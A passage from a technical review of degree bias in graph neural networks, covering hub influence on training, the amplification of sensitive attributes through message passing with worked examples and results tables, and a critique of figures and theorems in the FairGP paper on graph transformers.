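Σdx / Σd − E[x] = Cov(d, x) / E[d],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high-degree nodes tend to have high values of x. The eight members opened 3.25 adverts on average, but the average at the end of a link is 4.81, mostly because Ana opened eight. Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020), in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*, developed a theory of this generalized paradox alongside one for degree. The difference can also go the other way. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) proves that neighbours have less on average of the quantity 1/d, which it treats as a measure of loneliness. So neighbours over-represent a characteristic of hubs only if that characteristic goes together with degree across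 the network as a whole.

### Influence after many layers

In a model that only averages, the weight of node j's original features in node i's representation after k rounds is exactly the probability that a k-step random walk from i ends at j. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to graph convolutional networks with nonlinear functions. It measures the influence of j on i by taking the derivative of i's final representation with respect to j's input features and summing the absolute values of its entries. It then divides this sum by the total influence of all nodes on i.

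For a network that averages over each node and its neighbours, they proved that these shares equal, in expectation, the probabilities of a random walk that can also stay in place. The proof assumes that the nonlinear functions, which set negative values to zero, block each path through the network with the same probability. That is a strong simplification, but the influence patterns they plotted for trained networks closely resembled those of random walks.

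In a connected network, the probability that a long random walk ends at node j usually approaches

dⱼ / Σd,

wherever the walk began. To see why, suppose that a walker is already at each node with this probability. A walker at node i follows each of its links with probability 1/dᵢ, so every link carries the probability 1/Σd in each direction. Node j receives this amount along each of its dⱼ links, which adds up to dⱼ/Σd again, so another step changes nothing.

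The exception is a bipartite network, such as the star, where the nodes fall into two sets and links run only between the sets. A walk that starts at the hub is back at the hub after every even number of steps and at a leaf after every odd number, so the probabilities never settle. Adding a link from each node to itself makes them converge, to 5/13 for the hub and 2/13 for each leaf.

In this limit, every node has the same representation, an average of all nodes weighted by degree. The friendship paradox involves the same average, taken over the nodes at the ends of links. If the small network repeated its update indefinitely, all eight members would reach a value of 4.81, including Hugo, who opened no adverts. Ana alone would supply 6/16 of the weight. On Facebook's 2011 figures, a user with the maximum of 5,000 friends would count about 26 times as much as the average user and 50 times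 as much as the median user, but would still supply a tiny share of the total weight. Hubs as a group would have a share of the weight equal to their share of all link ends.

With the symmetric filter, the weight of node j's features in node i's representation approaches √(dᵢdⱼ)/Σd as layers are added, where d is a node's degree. Influence therefore grows with the square root of degree, so a node with 100 links has ten times the influence of a node with one link.

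Models used in practice have too few layers to reach this limit at every node. Xu and colleagues illustrate how nodes differ with a social network from Google+. A random walk from a node in its densely linked core soon covers almost the entire network. A walk from the sparsely linked periphery covers only a small fraction until it reaches the core after five steps, and then it spreads quickly. The same two or three layers can therefore give a core node information from most of the network, but a peripheral node information from only a handful of neighbours.

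### Influence on training

H2, the hypothesis that hubs have more influence on training, goes back to Tang and colleagues. They scored each node i by how strongly its representation depends on the features of the labelled nodes, and proved that in an untrained graph convolutional network this score grows with √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the node's degree. The symmetric filter multiplies a sum over dᵢ neighbours by 1/√dᵢ, so if each neighbour contributes the same expected amount, the total is proportional to dᵢ/√dᵢ = √dᵢ. Equal contributions are an assumption, but the scores that Tang and colleagues computed on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Reddit did rise with degree.

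This score measures influence in the opposite direction from the one H2 requires. It captures what node i receives from the labelled nodes, although Tang and colleagues interpret it as the effect of node i on training. The difference matters little with the symmetric filter, where the weights between two nodes are the same in both directions, but it matters a great deal with the random-walk filter. The factor in front of the sum is then 1/dᵢ, which cancels the number of neighbours, so the same argument gives a score that does not grow with degree.

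Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *RawlsGCN*, examined the training updates directly. A model learns by repeatedly changing its weights according to the gradient, which indicates how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. They showed that in each layer of a graph convolutional network the gradient is a sum over all nodes,

gradient = Σ cⱼ Iⱼ,

where cⱼ is the column sum of node j in the symmetric filter with self-links. The matrix Iⱼ combines node j's current representation with the average response of the loss to changes at j and its neighbours. Nodes with larger column sums therefore get more weight in the update, and Kang and colleagues found that these sums rise with degree in real networks.

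The formula doesn't establish their claim that this weighting is the root cause of degree bias. In the star, the hub's weight is 1.46 and the four leaves' weights add up to 3.26, so the leaves together outweigh the hub. The matrices Iⱼ also differ between nodes. If the model already classifies the labelled nodes around a hub confidently and correctly, changes there barely affect the loss, and the hub contributes little to the update despite its large weight.

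Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment that can test this explanation. They left the model's filter unchanged but computed the gradient with a different matrix, whose rows and columns all sum to one, so every node had equal weight in training. They trained two-layer networks with 20 labelled nodes per class and measured degree bias as the variance of the average loss across degrees. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network and a version whose gradient used symmetric normalization, which does not give nodes equal weight.

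| Network | Ordinary training | Symmetric gradient | Equal-weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 0.646 | 0.744 | 0.186 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.195 |
| Cora-ML | 0.392 | 0.199 | 0.232 |
| Citeseer | 0.353 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Training with equal weights gives lower bias than ordinary training on all six networks. But Kang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method and used published settings for ordinary training, so the symmetric gradient is the fairer comparison. Equal weights clearly reduce bias relative to the symmetric gradient only on the two Amazon networks, where the median node has 22 links. On the other four, where the median is between 2 and 10, the differences are within or close to the variation between runs. Unequal weights in training thus seem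 to cause much of the degree bias in some networks and little in others.

### How fast the model learns about each node

Subramonian and colleagues approached training from the other side and asked how much one update changes the loss of a given node. For the symmetric filter, and again without nonlinear functions between layers, their Theorem 4 states that

|change in the loss of node i| ≤ √dᵢ · √2 · η · ‖ε‖ · (S₀ + S₁ + … + S_L).

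The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and ‖ε‖ is the overall size of the model's errors on the training nodes in that update. S_l measures how similar the features l steps from node i are to the features l steps from those training nodes, giving less weight to features from hubs.

The factor √dᵢ comes from the symmetric filter, which makes a node's combined features larger by that factor. The model multiplies these features by its weights to get the node's class scores, and an update changes the weights by the same amount for all nodes. The node's loss can change by at most √2 times the change in its scores. If the other terms are equal, the bound on the change in loss is therefore ten times as high for a node with 100 links as for a node with one link. The loss of the low-degree node can then rise or fall only slowly.

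Subramonian and colleagues count this as support for H2. But H2 is the claim that hubs have more effect on training, and the factor √dᵢ shows that training can have more effect on hubs. The theorem also covers the effect of hubs on training, because each S_l includes a factor of √dₘ for every training node m. A labelled node with nine links can therefore change other nodes' losses three times as much as a labelled node with one link, if their surroundings are otherwise alike.

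Theorem 5, the corresponding result for the random-walk filter, has no degree factor, so any difference in speed must come from the similarity terms. Low-degree nodes can still be at a disadvantage because their small neighbourhoods often overlap less with those of the training nodes.

The experiments fit both theorems. On Citeseer, the training losses of the 100 highest-degree and 100 lowest-degree nodes overlapped for about the first 20 passes through the data with the random-walk and attention filters. With the symmetric filter, the loss of the high-degree nodes fell faster. On the other networks, the loss of high-degree nodes generally fell faster with the random-walk filter, except on chameleon and squirrel. In those two Wikipedia networks, the features around high-degree nodes do not resemble the features around training nodes.

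Differences in training speed matter most when training stops early, which Subramonian and colleagues consider likely for very large networks because computing power may allow only a few passes. But the gap on new nodes remained even after the models reached their maximum training accuracy, so degree bias does not require dominance in training, though such dominance can add to it.

### Does dominance grow with depth?

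According to H3, hubs have more influence on representations and predictions as the number of layers grows. This is only partly true in the small network. The table shows the total change in the other seven members' values when Ana or Dev opens one more advert. As before, each member's updated value is half their own value plus half the average of their neighbours' values.

| Rounds | Ana | Dev | Ratio |
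|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.08 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.23 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.32 | 8 |
| Many | 2.63 | 0.44 | 6 |

Ana's influence grows only slightly after the first round, while Dev's grows fivefold because his features gradually reach members beyond Ana. The ratio of Ana's influence to Dev's therefore falls from 27 to 6, which is also the ratio of their degrees.

The ratio shrinks so much because Ana's neighbours have few other links. If links form at random between nodes of given degrees, a node's expected column sum after one round is its degree divided by the mean degree, the same as in the limit. Adding layers then extends a hub's influence to more distant nodes without increasing its total influence. More layers can increase that total when hubs link mainly to other hubs, because the hubs' column sums are low after one round.

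Some evidence for H3 comes from recommender systems. In *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a simple graph-based recommender on data from the location-sharing site Gowalla. As they added layers, overall accuracy rose, but the share of recommendations going to items outside the most popular fifth fell significantly. In their analysis, an item's influence on users' representations during training grows with d^(3/2), where d is the item's number of links, so an item with 100 links would have 125 times the influence of an item with four.

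Part of that growth is specific to recommendation. The symmetric filter accounts for a factor of √d, as in Tang and colleagues' argument. The remaining factor of d arises because the training loss has a separate term for each link, so a popular item appears in many terms. In node classification, a labelled node has one term in the loss, whatever its degree. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model recommends popular items, not whether its predictions for them are more accurate.

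Subramonian and colleagues doubt H3 because degree bias already appears with three layers. But they used three layers throughout, so they did not measure whether degree bias increases with more layers. H3 could also be true about influence even if it does not explain the gap in accuracy.

The theory of Subramonian and colleagues suggests that using many layers may even reduce the gap. In the previous section, hubs had an advantage because two random walks from a hub were less likely to end at the same node. The probability that a long walk ends at a given node doesn't depend on where the walk starts, so this advantage disappears from the terms for distant neighbours. In the small network, two long walks end at the same member with probability 0.20, whether both start from Ana or both start from Hugo. Subramonian and colleagues add that representations become more alike as layers are added,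 which weakens the evidence for the correct class and so weakens one source of degree bias.

Hoang and Lee (2023), in *Mitigating Degree Biases in Message Passing Mechanism by Utilizing Community Structures*, argue that hubs may suffer from receiving too much information. Repeated averaging can make their representations too similar to those of other nodes (over-smoothing), and a fixed list of numbers may be too short to hold what many neighbours send (over-squashing). Their measurements support only their other claim, that low-degree nodes receive too little information. The graph transformer has a higher error rate on low-degree nodes in Cora, as it does in the two Amazon networks. If hubs do receive too much information, the harm on these networks was smaller than the benefit of having more neighbours.

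## How does message passing amplify sensitive attributes, and what does degree add?

A graph neural network can make predictions that depend on people's age group or region even if it never receives this information. Neighbours often belong to the same group, so averaging over them strengthens faint signs of group membership in the features. A high degree makes these signs clearer, but it produces a gap between groups only when the groups also differ in their features or in their number of links.

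### How a model recovers an attribute it never receives

Deleting age from a dataset leaves the features correlated with age, such as hobbies or years of work experience. One person's hobbies are weak evidence of their age, but the average hobbies of twenty friends are much stronger evidence if most of the friends are about the same age as the person. Message passing computes such averages for every node, so any age-related feature that helps predict the label also brings in information about age.

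In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested whether message passing amplifies sensitive attributes. They used Pokec-z, a sample of users of the Slovak social network Pokec, with region as the sensitive attribute. They trained a graph convolutional network and an ordinary neural network without message passing to predict the field in which each user works. Neither network received region as an input. They then froze the first layer of each network and trained a simple classifier to predict region from that layer's output.

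With the ordinary network's representations, the classifier assigned everyone to the larger region, even users whose neighbours all lived in the smaller one. With the graph network's representations, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours lived mostly in the smaller region. The ordinary network's representations may still have contained some information about region, but too little to change the classifier's best guess, since the larger region has nearly twice as many users.

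Outsiders who see only a model's predictions may learn less. *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (2023) found that access to the links made no noticeable difference when attackers tried to infer binary attributes, except on Facebook data. The attacks generally revealed no more than standard methods for filling in missing data.

### Models with and without links

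*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) made an early comparison using Pokec-z, a similar sample called Pokec-n, and a network of 403 NBA basketball players with links from Twitter. For the players, the sensitive attribute was whether they came from the United States or overseas, and the task was to predict whether their salary was above the median. One of the four models used only the features. Another also used a numerical summary of each node's position in the network, computed from random walks, but did no message passing. The table gives the group gaps in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

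| Network | Measure | Features only | Features and position | Graph convolution | Graph attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | ΔSP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | ΔEO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Pokec-n | ΔSP | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Pokec-n | ΔEO | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| NBA | ΔSP | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| NBA | ΔEO | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

On both Pokec networks, ΔSP more than doubled with message passing. But adding positions also raised it substantially, so the links can reveal region without message passing. The graph convolutional network was five to eight points more accurate than the model that used only features. Better accuracy can increase ΔSP if the true labels differ between groups, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in ΔEO, because a perfect model would have a ΔEO of zero.

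The networks differ greatly in sensitive homophily. By Dai and Wang's counts, about 96% of links in each Pokec network join users from the same region, whereas random linking would give 54% in Pokec-z and 59% in Pokec-n. In the basketball network, 73% of links join players who share the sensitive attribute, compared with 61% under random linking. The basketball network also has the smallest increase in ΔSP from the features-only model to the graph convolutional network, and that increase is close to the variation between runs.

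Later comparisons are less clear. *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a ΔSP on Pokec-z of 1.6 points for a model without links and 2.4 to 4.8 for four graph models. On the NBA network, ΔSP was 22.4 without links and 20.1 to 26.5 with them, and three of the four graph models had a lower ΔEO than the model without links. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over several datasets. ΔSP was 8.6 points for a graph convolutional network, 12.0 for a graph attention network and 8.5 for an ordinary neural network, with spreads of about 10 to 19 points. Links therefore widen group gaps on some networks, most clearly the strongly divided Pokec networks, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so in general.

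### Structural bias

Researchers have varied links and features separately to find out how much of a gap comes from the links. In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022) define attribute bias as a difference between groups in the distribution of any feature, and structural bias as such a difference after the features have spread along the links. They measure each by averaging, over all features, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For structural bias, they first combine features from nodes several steps away, usually giving distant nodes less weight.

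They illustrated the definitions with two simulated networks of 500 men and 500 women. In the first, features differed strongly between men and women, but the links were random. Message passing brought the two distributions closer together. In the second, men's and women's features had the same distribution, but the men with the highest values formed a separate community, as did the women with the lowest values. Message passing then created a difference between the men's and women's distributions.

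The difference arises because links depend on the features as well as on gender. The men with the highest values average mainly with one another, so their values remain high. The remaining men, whose values are below average, average with women whose values are above average, so both end up near the average. The men's mean therefore rises and the women's falls. If links depended only on gender and the features had the same distribution in both groups, averaging would not separate the group means.

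The definition does not isolate the effect of links. In the network with random links, people had only about two neighbours on average. If each person's new value were a plain average of their own value and their neighbours' values, about 43% of the original difference between men and women would remain. Under the definition, that remainder would count as structural bias even though the links are unrelated to gender.

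In *MAPPING*, Song and Palanisamy (2024) tested all four combinations of biased and debiased features and links in a simulated network with two sensitive attributes. They measured ΔSP for each attribute and the distance correlation between the predictions and both attributes together, which is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attributes. All values are percentages.

| Features | Links | Distance correlation | ΔSP, minor attribute | ΔSP, major attribute |
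|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 12.6 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Biased | Debiased | 26.8 | 29.2 | 15.4 |
| Debiased | Biased | 17.0 | 11.9 | 35.9 |
| Biased | Biased | 27.5 | 11.6 | 35.8 |

Song and Palanisamy conclude from the distance correlations that features cause most of the bias and that links mainly amplify it. ΔSP supports this for the minor attribute. For the major attribute, however, biased links raise ΔSP by 25 points and biased features raise it by only 5, so whether features or links contribute more bias depends on the attribute and the measure. When the other features were biased, deleting the sensitive attributes only reduced the distance correlation between the features and those attributes from 72.8% to 72.7%.

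### When averaging makes groups easier to tell apart

Averaging over neighbours brings the group means closer together, because some neighbours belong to the other group, but it also reduces the random variation within each group. In the small professional network from the first section, the younger members opened an average of 3.5 more adverts than the older ones. After one round of message passing, the difference is 2.1.

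Jiang and colleagues worked out which effect is stronger in a random network whose links depend only on group membership. They measure bias by how much the features reveal about a node's group, using an upper bound on the mutual information between the two. If the features are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, this bound grows with the squared difference between the group means divided by the variance. Averaging multiplies the difference between the means by a factor λ and divides the variance by ζ, the expected number of nodes in the average. Bias therefore increases if

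λ²ζ > 1.

With groups of different sizes, ζ is the smaller of the two groups' values. For a large network with equal groups, d links per node on average and a share h of links within groups, the quantities are

λ = (d(2h − 1) + 1) / (d + 1) and ζ = d + 1,

where the added ones represent the node itself. With 10 links and 80% of them within groups, λ is 0.64 and λ²ζ is 4.5, so the difference between groups more than doubles relative to the variation within them. The condition requires h to exceed 0.68 with 2 links, 0.62 with 10 and 0.56 with 50. Because λ is squared, a strong preference for the other group also meets the condition when nodes have enough links. *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* covers both situations: this 2024 paper compares how many neighbours each node has in the two groups, and uses that balance to bound the distance between the groups' averaged features.

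Jiang and colleagues' simulations matched the theorem. In networks with around 10,000 nodes, message passing generally increased the group gap more when sensitive homophily was higher. The effect also grew with link density and the number of nodes, both of which raise the average degree. It was stronger when the groups were similar in size, partly because the share of within-group links expected by chance depends on the groups' relative sizes. A network with 80% of its links within groups is far above the 50% expected by chance for equal groups, but below the 82% expected when one group makes up 90% of the population.

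More links do not increase bias if they weaken homophily. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) added random links to a network from the software site GitHub, and the ΔSP of a graph convolutional network fell from 12.5 to 11.0 points.

The proof by Jiang and colleagues does not account for chance differences in the mix of neighbours. Some nodes happen to have more neighbours from the other group, which adds variation within each group. This variation matters little when a feature differs only slightly between groups, but it weakens the effect when the difference is large.

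Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They prove that one round of averaging multiplies the mean squared distance between nodes and the centre of their group by the average of 1/d, where d is a node's degree. If half of the nodes have one link and half have 25, this factor is 0.52, of which the nodes with one link contribute 0.50 and those with 25 contribute 0.02. However, the proof assumes that the group centres stay fixed and that all pairs of nodes are equally likely to have a link. These assumptions conflict, since random links mix the groups and pull their centres together, as in the simulation by Dong and colleagues. The theorem describes the loss of variation but leaves out λ. A separate result shows that the group centres coincide if every node's neighbourhood, including the node itself, has the same mix of groups.

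Other analyses focus on group means. In *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Kose and Shen (2022) derived an upper bound on the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the averaged representations. The bound depends on the share of links that connect different groups. Degree affects it only indirectly, because the bound divides by the spread of the averaged representations, which shrinks as nodes get more neighbours. In *FairGAT* (2023), Kose and Shen extended the approach to attention. If every node has a neighbour in the other group and gives a share a of its attention to that group, the difference between group means is multiplied by |2a − 1|. With 20% of attention going to the other group, the factor is 0.6 for any number of links. *FairProp* points out that the 2023 bound becomes looser as the network grows, so it is better for identifying sources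 of bias than for predicting their size.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain why the difference between groups can last through many rounds. They treat message passing as a process like the spread of heat, in which the node values are a sum of fixed patterns (eigenvectors) that fade at different rates. A pattern fades slowly if neighbours have similar values in it. When few links cross between two groups, this is true of a pattern that is high in one group and low in the other, so the group difference outlasts most others. For example, if every node in two equal groups has 95% of its neighbours in its own group, replacing each node's value with the average of its neighbours' values leaves 90% of the difference after one round, 81% after two and 35% after ten. If the groups have no links between them, the difference never disappears.

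### First illustration: influence without separation

The theorems use the average degree, so they do not show what happens when some people have many more links than others. Suppose a connected network has 30 younger members, who average 16 links, and 70 older members, who average 4. The younger members then have 480 of the 760 link ends, or 63%, although they are only 30% of the members.

In the many-layer limit from the previous section, the random-walk filter gives everyone the same degree-weighted average. Suppose the network is not bipartite and a feature is 1 for every younger member and 0 for every older one. Everyone's value approaches 0.63, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, the extra weight on well-connected members changes the prediction from negative to positive for all 100 people. Because both groups get the same prediction, ΔSP is zero in the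 limit, whereas it would be 1 if the model used the original feature.

Equal predictions can still lead to unequal errors. If the correct label is positive for the younger members and negative for the older ones, the model, which predicts positive for everyone, is right about all 30 younger members and wrong about all 70 older ones. ΔSP does not measure this difference, and ΔEO is undefined because no older member has a positive label.

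The symmetric filter gives a different result because it multiplies the shared value by a factor that grows with the square root of a node's degree. If every member has the average degree of their group, the younger members' values approach 0.63 and the older members' values approach 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.5, ΔSP is 1. The younger members' values would be twice the older members' even if the original feature were the same for everyone, because the representation depends on degree, which differs between the groups.

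### Second illustration: more links make a weak difference clearer

Degree can also matter when both groups have the same number of links. Suppose two groups of equal size have means half a standard deviation apart on one feature, and 80% of each node's neighbours belong to its own group. Given the groups, the feature values are independent and normally distributed. The model averages the neighbours' values once, excluding the node's own, and predicts a positive label if the average is above the midpoint between the group means.

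Averaging over d neighbours multiplies the difference between the group means by λ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the degree d, and divides the standard deviation within each group by √d. The ratio of the two, which measures how separable the groups are, therefore changes by a factor of about λ√d.

| Links | Difference between means | Noise | Change in separability | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.5 | 1 | – | 0.20 |
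| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | × 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | × 3 | 0.55 |

Message passing reduces the group gap for nodes with one link and nearly triples it for nodes with 25. It makes the groups easier to separate once a node has more than 1/λ² links, which here means three or more. If only 55% of neighbours belonged to a node's own group, λ would be 0.1 and a node would need more than 100 links.

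The group of a high-degree node, or hub, is easier to infer because the hub averages values from many neighbours, while a node whose only neighbour is that hub still receives a single noisy value. This averaging makes predictions more accurate for hubs, but it also reveals more about their group. The effect comes from what hubs receive and doesn't depend on their influence on other nodes.

The illustration probably overstates the effect in real networks, because neighbours' noise does not fully average out there, for the reason given in the second section. The formula also fails for features that differ strongly between groups, because chance differences in the mix of neighbours then add substantial noise. If the original difference were three standard deviations, separability would be multiplied by 0.77 at four links and by 1.9 at 25.

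The groups' average values differ by 0.3 at every degree, so the gap grows with degree only because the cut-off turns values into yes-or-no predictions. *FairProp* correspondingly proves that when a model predicts a number through a linear final layer, the gap between groups' average predictions depends on the group means and not on the variation within groups.

A literature search found no study that reports ΔSP or the leakage of sensitive attributes separately for low-degree and high-degree nodes, so this prediction remains untested. Degree statistical parity, a measure described in *Networked Inequality*, compares predictions between nodes of different degrees, not between sensitive groups. The closest privacy studies concern other kinds of information. *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that degree strongly affects how well attackers can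 tell whether a node was in the training data. *GNNBleed* (2023) studied attacks that reveal a node's links. In one test on data from the music site LastFM, the attack found 97% of the links of users with five or fewer links and 99% for users with ten or more, a difference the paper does not consider significant.

### Conditions for a group gap

If two groups have the same distribution of features, labels, links and neighbourhoods, a model that does not receive the sensitive attribute will treat them alike on average, however much influence hubs have. Degree therefore leads to a gap between groups only when the groups differ in some way.

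| Groups differ in | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Most links are within groups, and nodes have more than about 1/λ² links | Larger ΔSP among high-degree nodes |
| Degree | The model predicts high-degree nodes more accurately | More errors in the group with fewer links |
| Degree | Random-walk filter, with a cut-off away from the average | ΔSP even if the group means are equal |
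| Degree | Symmetric filter | ΔSP because representations depend on degree |
| Features and degree | Many layers, and features that mislead the model about the other group | More errors in the group with fewer links |

Groups can differ in degree for several reasons, including recommendation algorithms that add to an existing advantage. The resulting difference in error rates may be small. On Pubmed, the baseline model from the second section had an F1 score of about 0.84 for nodes with one link and 0.91 for nodes with three to seven. Suppose these scores were accuracies for people, and that 60% of one group but only 30% of another had one link, while everyone else had three to seven links. The error rates of the two groups would differ by only about two percentage points.

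A difference in degree can also produce unequal predictions when the feature has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose each member of one group has 25 links, each member of the other has 4, and the model averages a feature with a standard deviation of 1 over their neighbours. The averages then have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the well-connected group and 0.5 in the other. If a positive prediction requires an average at least 0.3 above the mean, about 7% of the well-connected group and 27% of the other group receive one, so ΔSP is 0.21. If the cut-off is instead 0.3 below the mean, the well-connected group receives positive predictions at the higher rate.

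This example reconciles two seemingly contradictory results. *FairProp* identifies variation within groups as a possible source of unequal predictions, while Lin and colleagues treat a loss of variation as an increase in bias. Less variation makes the groups easier to separate when their means differ, but even if the means are equal, the groups' predictions can still differ when one group varies more than the other.

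In practice, the difference between the means seems to matter more. *FairProp* tested a graph neural network that first processes each node's features and then averages them over the graph. Equalizing the group means after every round of averaging reduced ΔSP by a factor of 5 to 33 on four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 6.6 to 0.2 points. The method did not equalize the groups' degrees, so most of the gap on these datasets could be removed without a separate correction for degree.

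## Do predictions follow the demographics of the best-connected nodes?

*FairGP* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim most directly. It reports that graph transformers, in which every node can attend to every other, favour whichever group is more common among high-degree nodes, even if the other group is larger overall. Luo and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey. In all six comparisons, the favoured group is the one more common among high-degree nodes, but the figures conflict with other results in *FairGP*, and differences in the true labels could produce the same pattern. The theorems meant to explain the pattern do not involve degree.

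### Six comparisons from four networks

Two of the networks are the Pokec samples from the previous section, which Luo and colleagues analysed once by region and once by gender. The third, Credit, covers 30,000 credit card customers and links those with similar spending and payment patterns. The task is to predict who will default the following month. AMiner-L links 129,726 researchers to their co-authors. Its sensitive attribute is the continent where a researcher works, and the task is to predict their field. In the table, A is the group coded as 1, and each cell gives the leading group and its ratio to the other.

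| Network | Attribute | All nodes | Nodes with more than 100 links | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Age | A, 10.17 | A, 2.25 | A, 2.94 |
| Pokec-z | Region | A, 1.82 | B, 1.29 | B, 2.63 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | equal | B, 1.25 | B, 3.10 |
| Pokec-n | Region | A, 2.12 | A, 2.51 | A, 3.50 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | A, 1.26 | B, 1.37 | B, 2.69 |
| AMiner-L | Continent | A, 1.18 | B, 1.36 | B, 6.81 |

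In every row, the group that has more of the hubs also leads in positive predictions, even in the three rows where the other group is larger overall. When Pokec-z is split by region, for example, group A is larger by 1.82 to 1, but group B leads by 1.29 to 1 among the hubs and by 2.63 to 1 in positive predictions.

The sizes of the ratios match much less closely than their directions. Predictions are more lopsided than hubs in every row, and AMiner-L has by far the most lopsided predictions, although its hubs are about as balanced as those in Pokec-n by gender. The six rows are not independent, because each Pokec network appears twice with the same users, links and task. If each of the four networks had a 50% chance of matching in direction, all four would match with a probability of 1 in 16.

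The cut-off for hubs is the same for all the networks, although they differ in density. A node with 100 links has about four times the mean degree in Pokec-z and 11 times the mean in Credit and AMiner-L.

### Ratios of people and ratios of rates

The first two ratios in the table compare numbers of people, but the appendix to *FairGP* defines the last as a ratio of rates, such as P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) / P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1). If a model gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate, this ratio is 1 whatever the size of the groups, so a difference between the first and last columns is not a sign of bias. In Credit, equal treatment would give a ratio of 1, not 10.17.

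The ratios also conflict with the group gaps that Luo and colleagues report for a transformer without partitioning. *Fairness-aware Optimal Graph Filter Design* (2023) reports that the labelled Pokec-z users are split almost evenly between two classes, with 3,856 in one and 3,803 in the other. If the model also makes positive predictions for about half of the users, a ratio of 2.63 implies positive prediction rates of roughly 31% for group A and 82% for group B. The difference between these rates, ΔSP, would be about 50 percentage points, but Luo and colleagues report 2.14.

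Positive prediction rates of 1.3% and 3.5% would fit both the ratio and the gap, but not the reported accuracy of 66%. If the labels are evenly split, a model that made so few positive predictions could classify only about 52% of users correctly. Treating the last column as a ratio of people makes the conflict worse. Unless the ratios come from a differently trained model, some of these figures must be wrong.

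### Distant nodes are not hubs

Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to global attention, which they believe concentrates on "higher-order" nodes. In *FairGP* these are the nodes with more than 100 links. The survey by Luo and colleagues also equates higher-order with high-degree, and calls the dominance of such nodes "over-globalizing". Both works cite *Less is More* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the terms differently. In that paper, higher-order nodes are many links away from a given node, and over-globalizing means giving them too much attention.

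For three citation networks and two heterophilic networks, Xing and colleagues added up the attention each node gives to all nodes k links away and averaged the totals over each network. Most attention went to distant nodes in all five, although in the citation networks nearby papers are more likely to share a paper's label. They did not measure how attention varies with degree.

The small professional network from the first section shows how attention to distant nodes differs from attention to hubs. Ana, the hub, is one link away from six members and two links away from Hugo, so attention to members three links away never reaches her. Hubs are usually close to most other nodes, so attention to distant nodes, if anything, favors nodes that are not hubs.

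Most nodes are distant from any given node, so even uniform attention would go mostly to distant nodes. The attention that Xing and colleagues measured in a plain transformer was not far from uniform in at least one respect. Their figures imply that about 17% of attention on Cora went to papers with the same label, while uniform attention would give 14% if the seven classes were equally common. *Generalized Graph Transformer Variational Autoencoder* (2025) likewise found almost the same average attention at every distance in the first layer of its model on Cora. If attention were uniform across nodes, a hub would receive as much as any other node.

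The attention formula itself does not favour hubs. The weight that node u gives to node v is

Â[u,v] = exp(q_u · k_v / √d) / Σ_w exp(q_u · k_w / √d),

where the model computes the lists of numbers q and k from the nodes' representations, and d is their length. Links do not appear in the formula. *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers without Message Passing* (2023) describes attention as "innately invariant to node degrees" and adds degree to the model separately for that reason.

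Degree can still have an effect if the input features describe each node's position in the network. For example, *FairGP* adds the leading eigenvectors of the network to the features, and the first of these usually has larger values at well-connected nodes. The model could therefore give hubs more attention, but measurements are needed to tell whether it does.

The closest evidence comes from *SGFormer* (2023), which plotted the attention weights of a graph transformer and found a few nodes that received large weights from many others. It compares them to hubs because of their influence. But it found that the attention pattern differed considerably from the graph's links, so these nodes don't necessarily have many links.

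### Theorem 1: attention between groups

Let s be the list of sensitive attributes, coded 0 and 1, and let Â be the matrix of attention weights. Then Âs gives the share of each node's attention that goes to group 1. Luo and colleagues treat a model as fairer when Âs is closer to s, and Theorem 1 limits the distance between them:

‖s − Âs‖₂ ≤ Σ Â[u,v], added up over all pairs u, v from different groups.

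The proof uses the fact that each node's attention weights add up to one. The entry for node u in s − Âs is therefore, apart from its sign, the share of u's attention that goes to the other group. The left side of the inequality is the square root of the sum of the squared shares, and the right side is the sum of the shares. Since no share is negative, the left side can't exceed the right.

The theorem is correct, but it has no term for degree, so a given amount of attention to the other group counts the same whether it goes to a hub or to a node with one link. Luo and colleagues bring in degree only afterwards, citing Xing and colleagues for the statement that attention concentrates on higher-order nodes.

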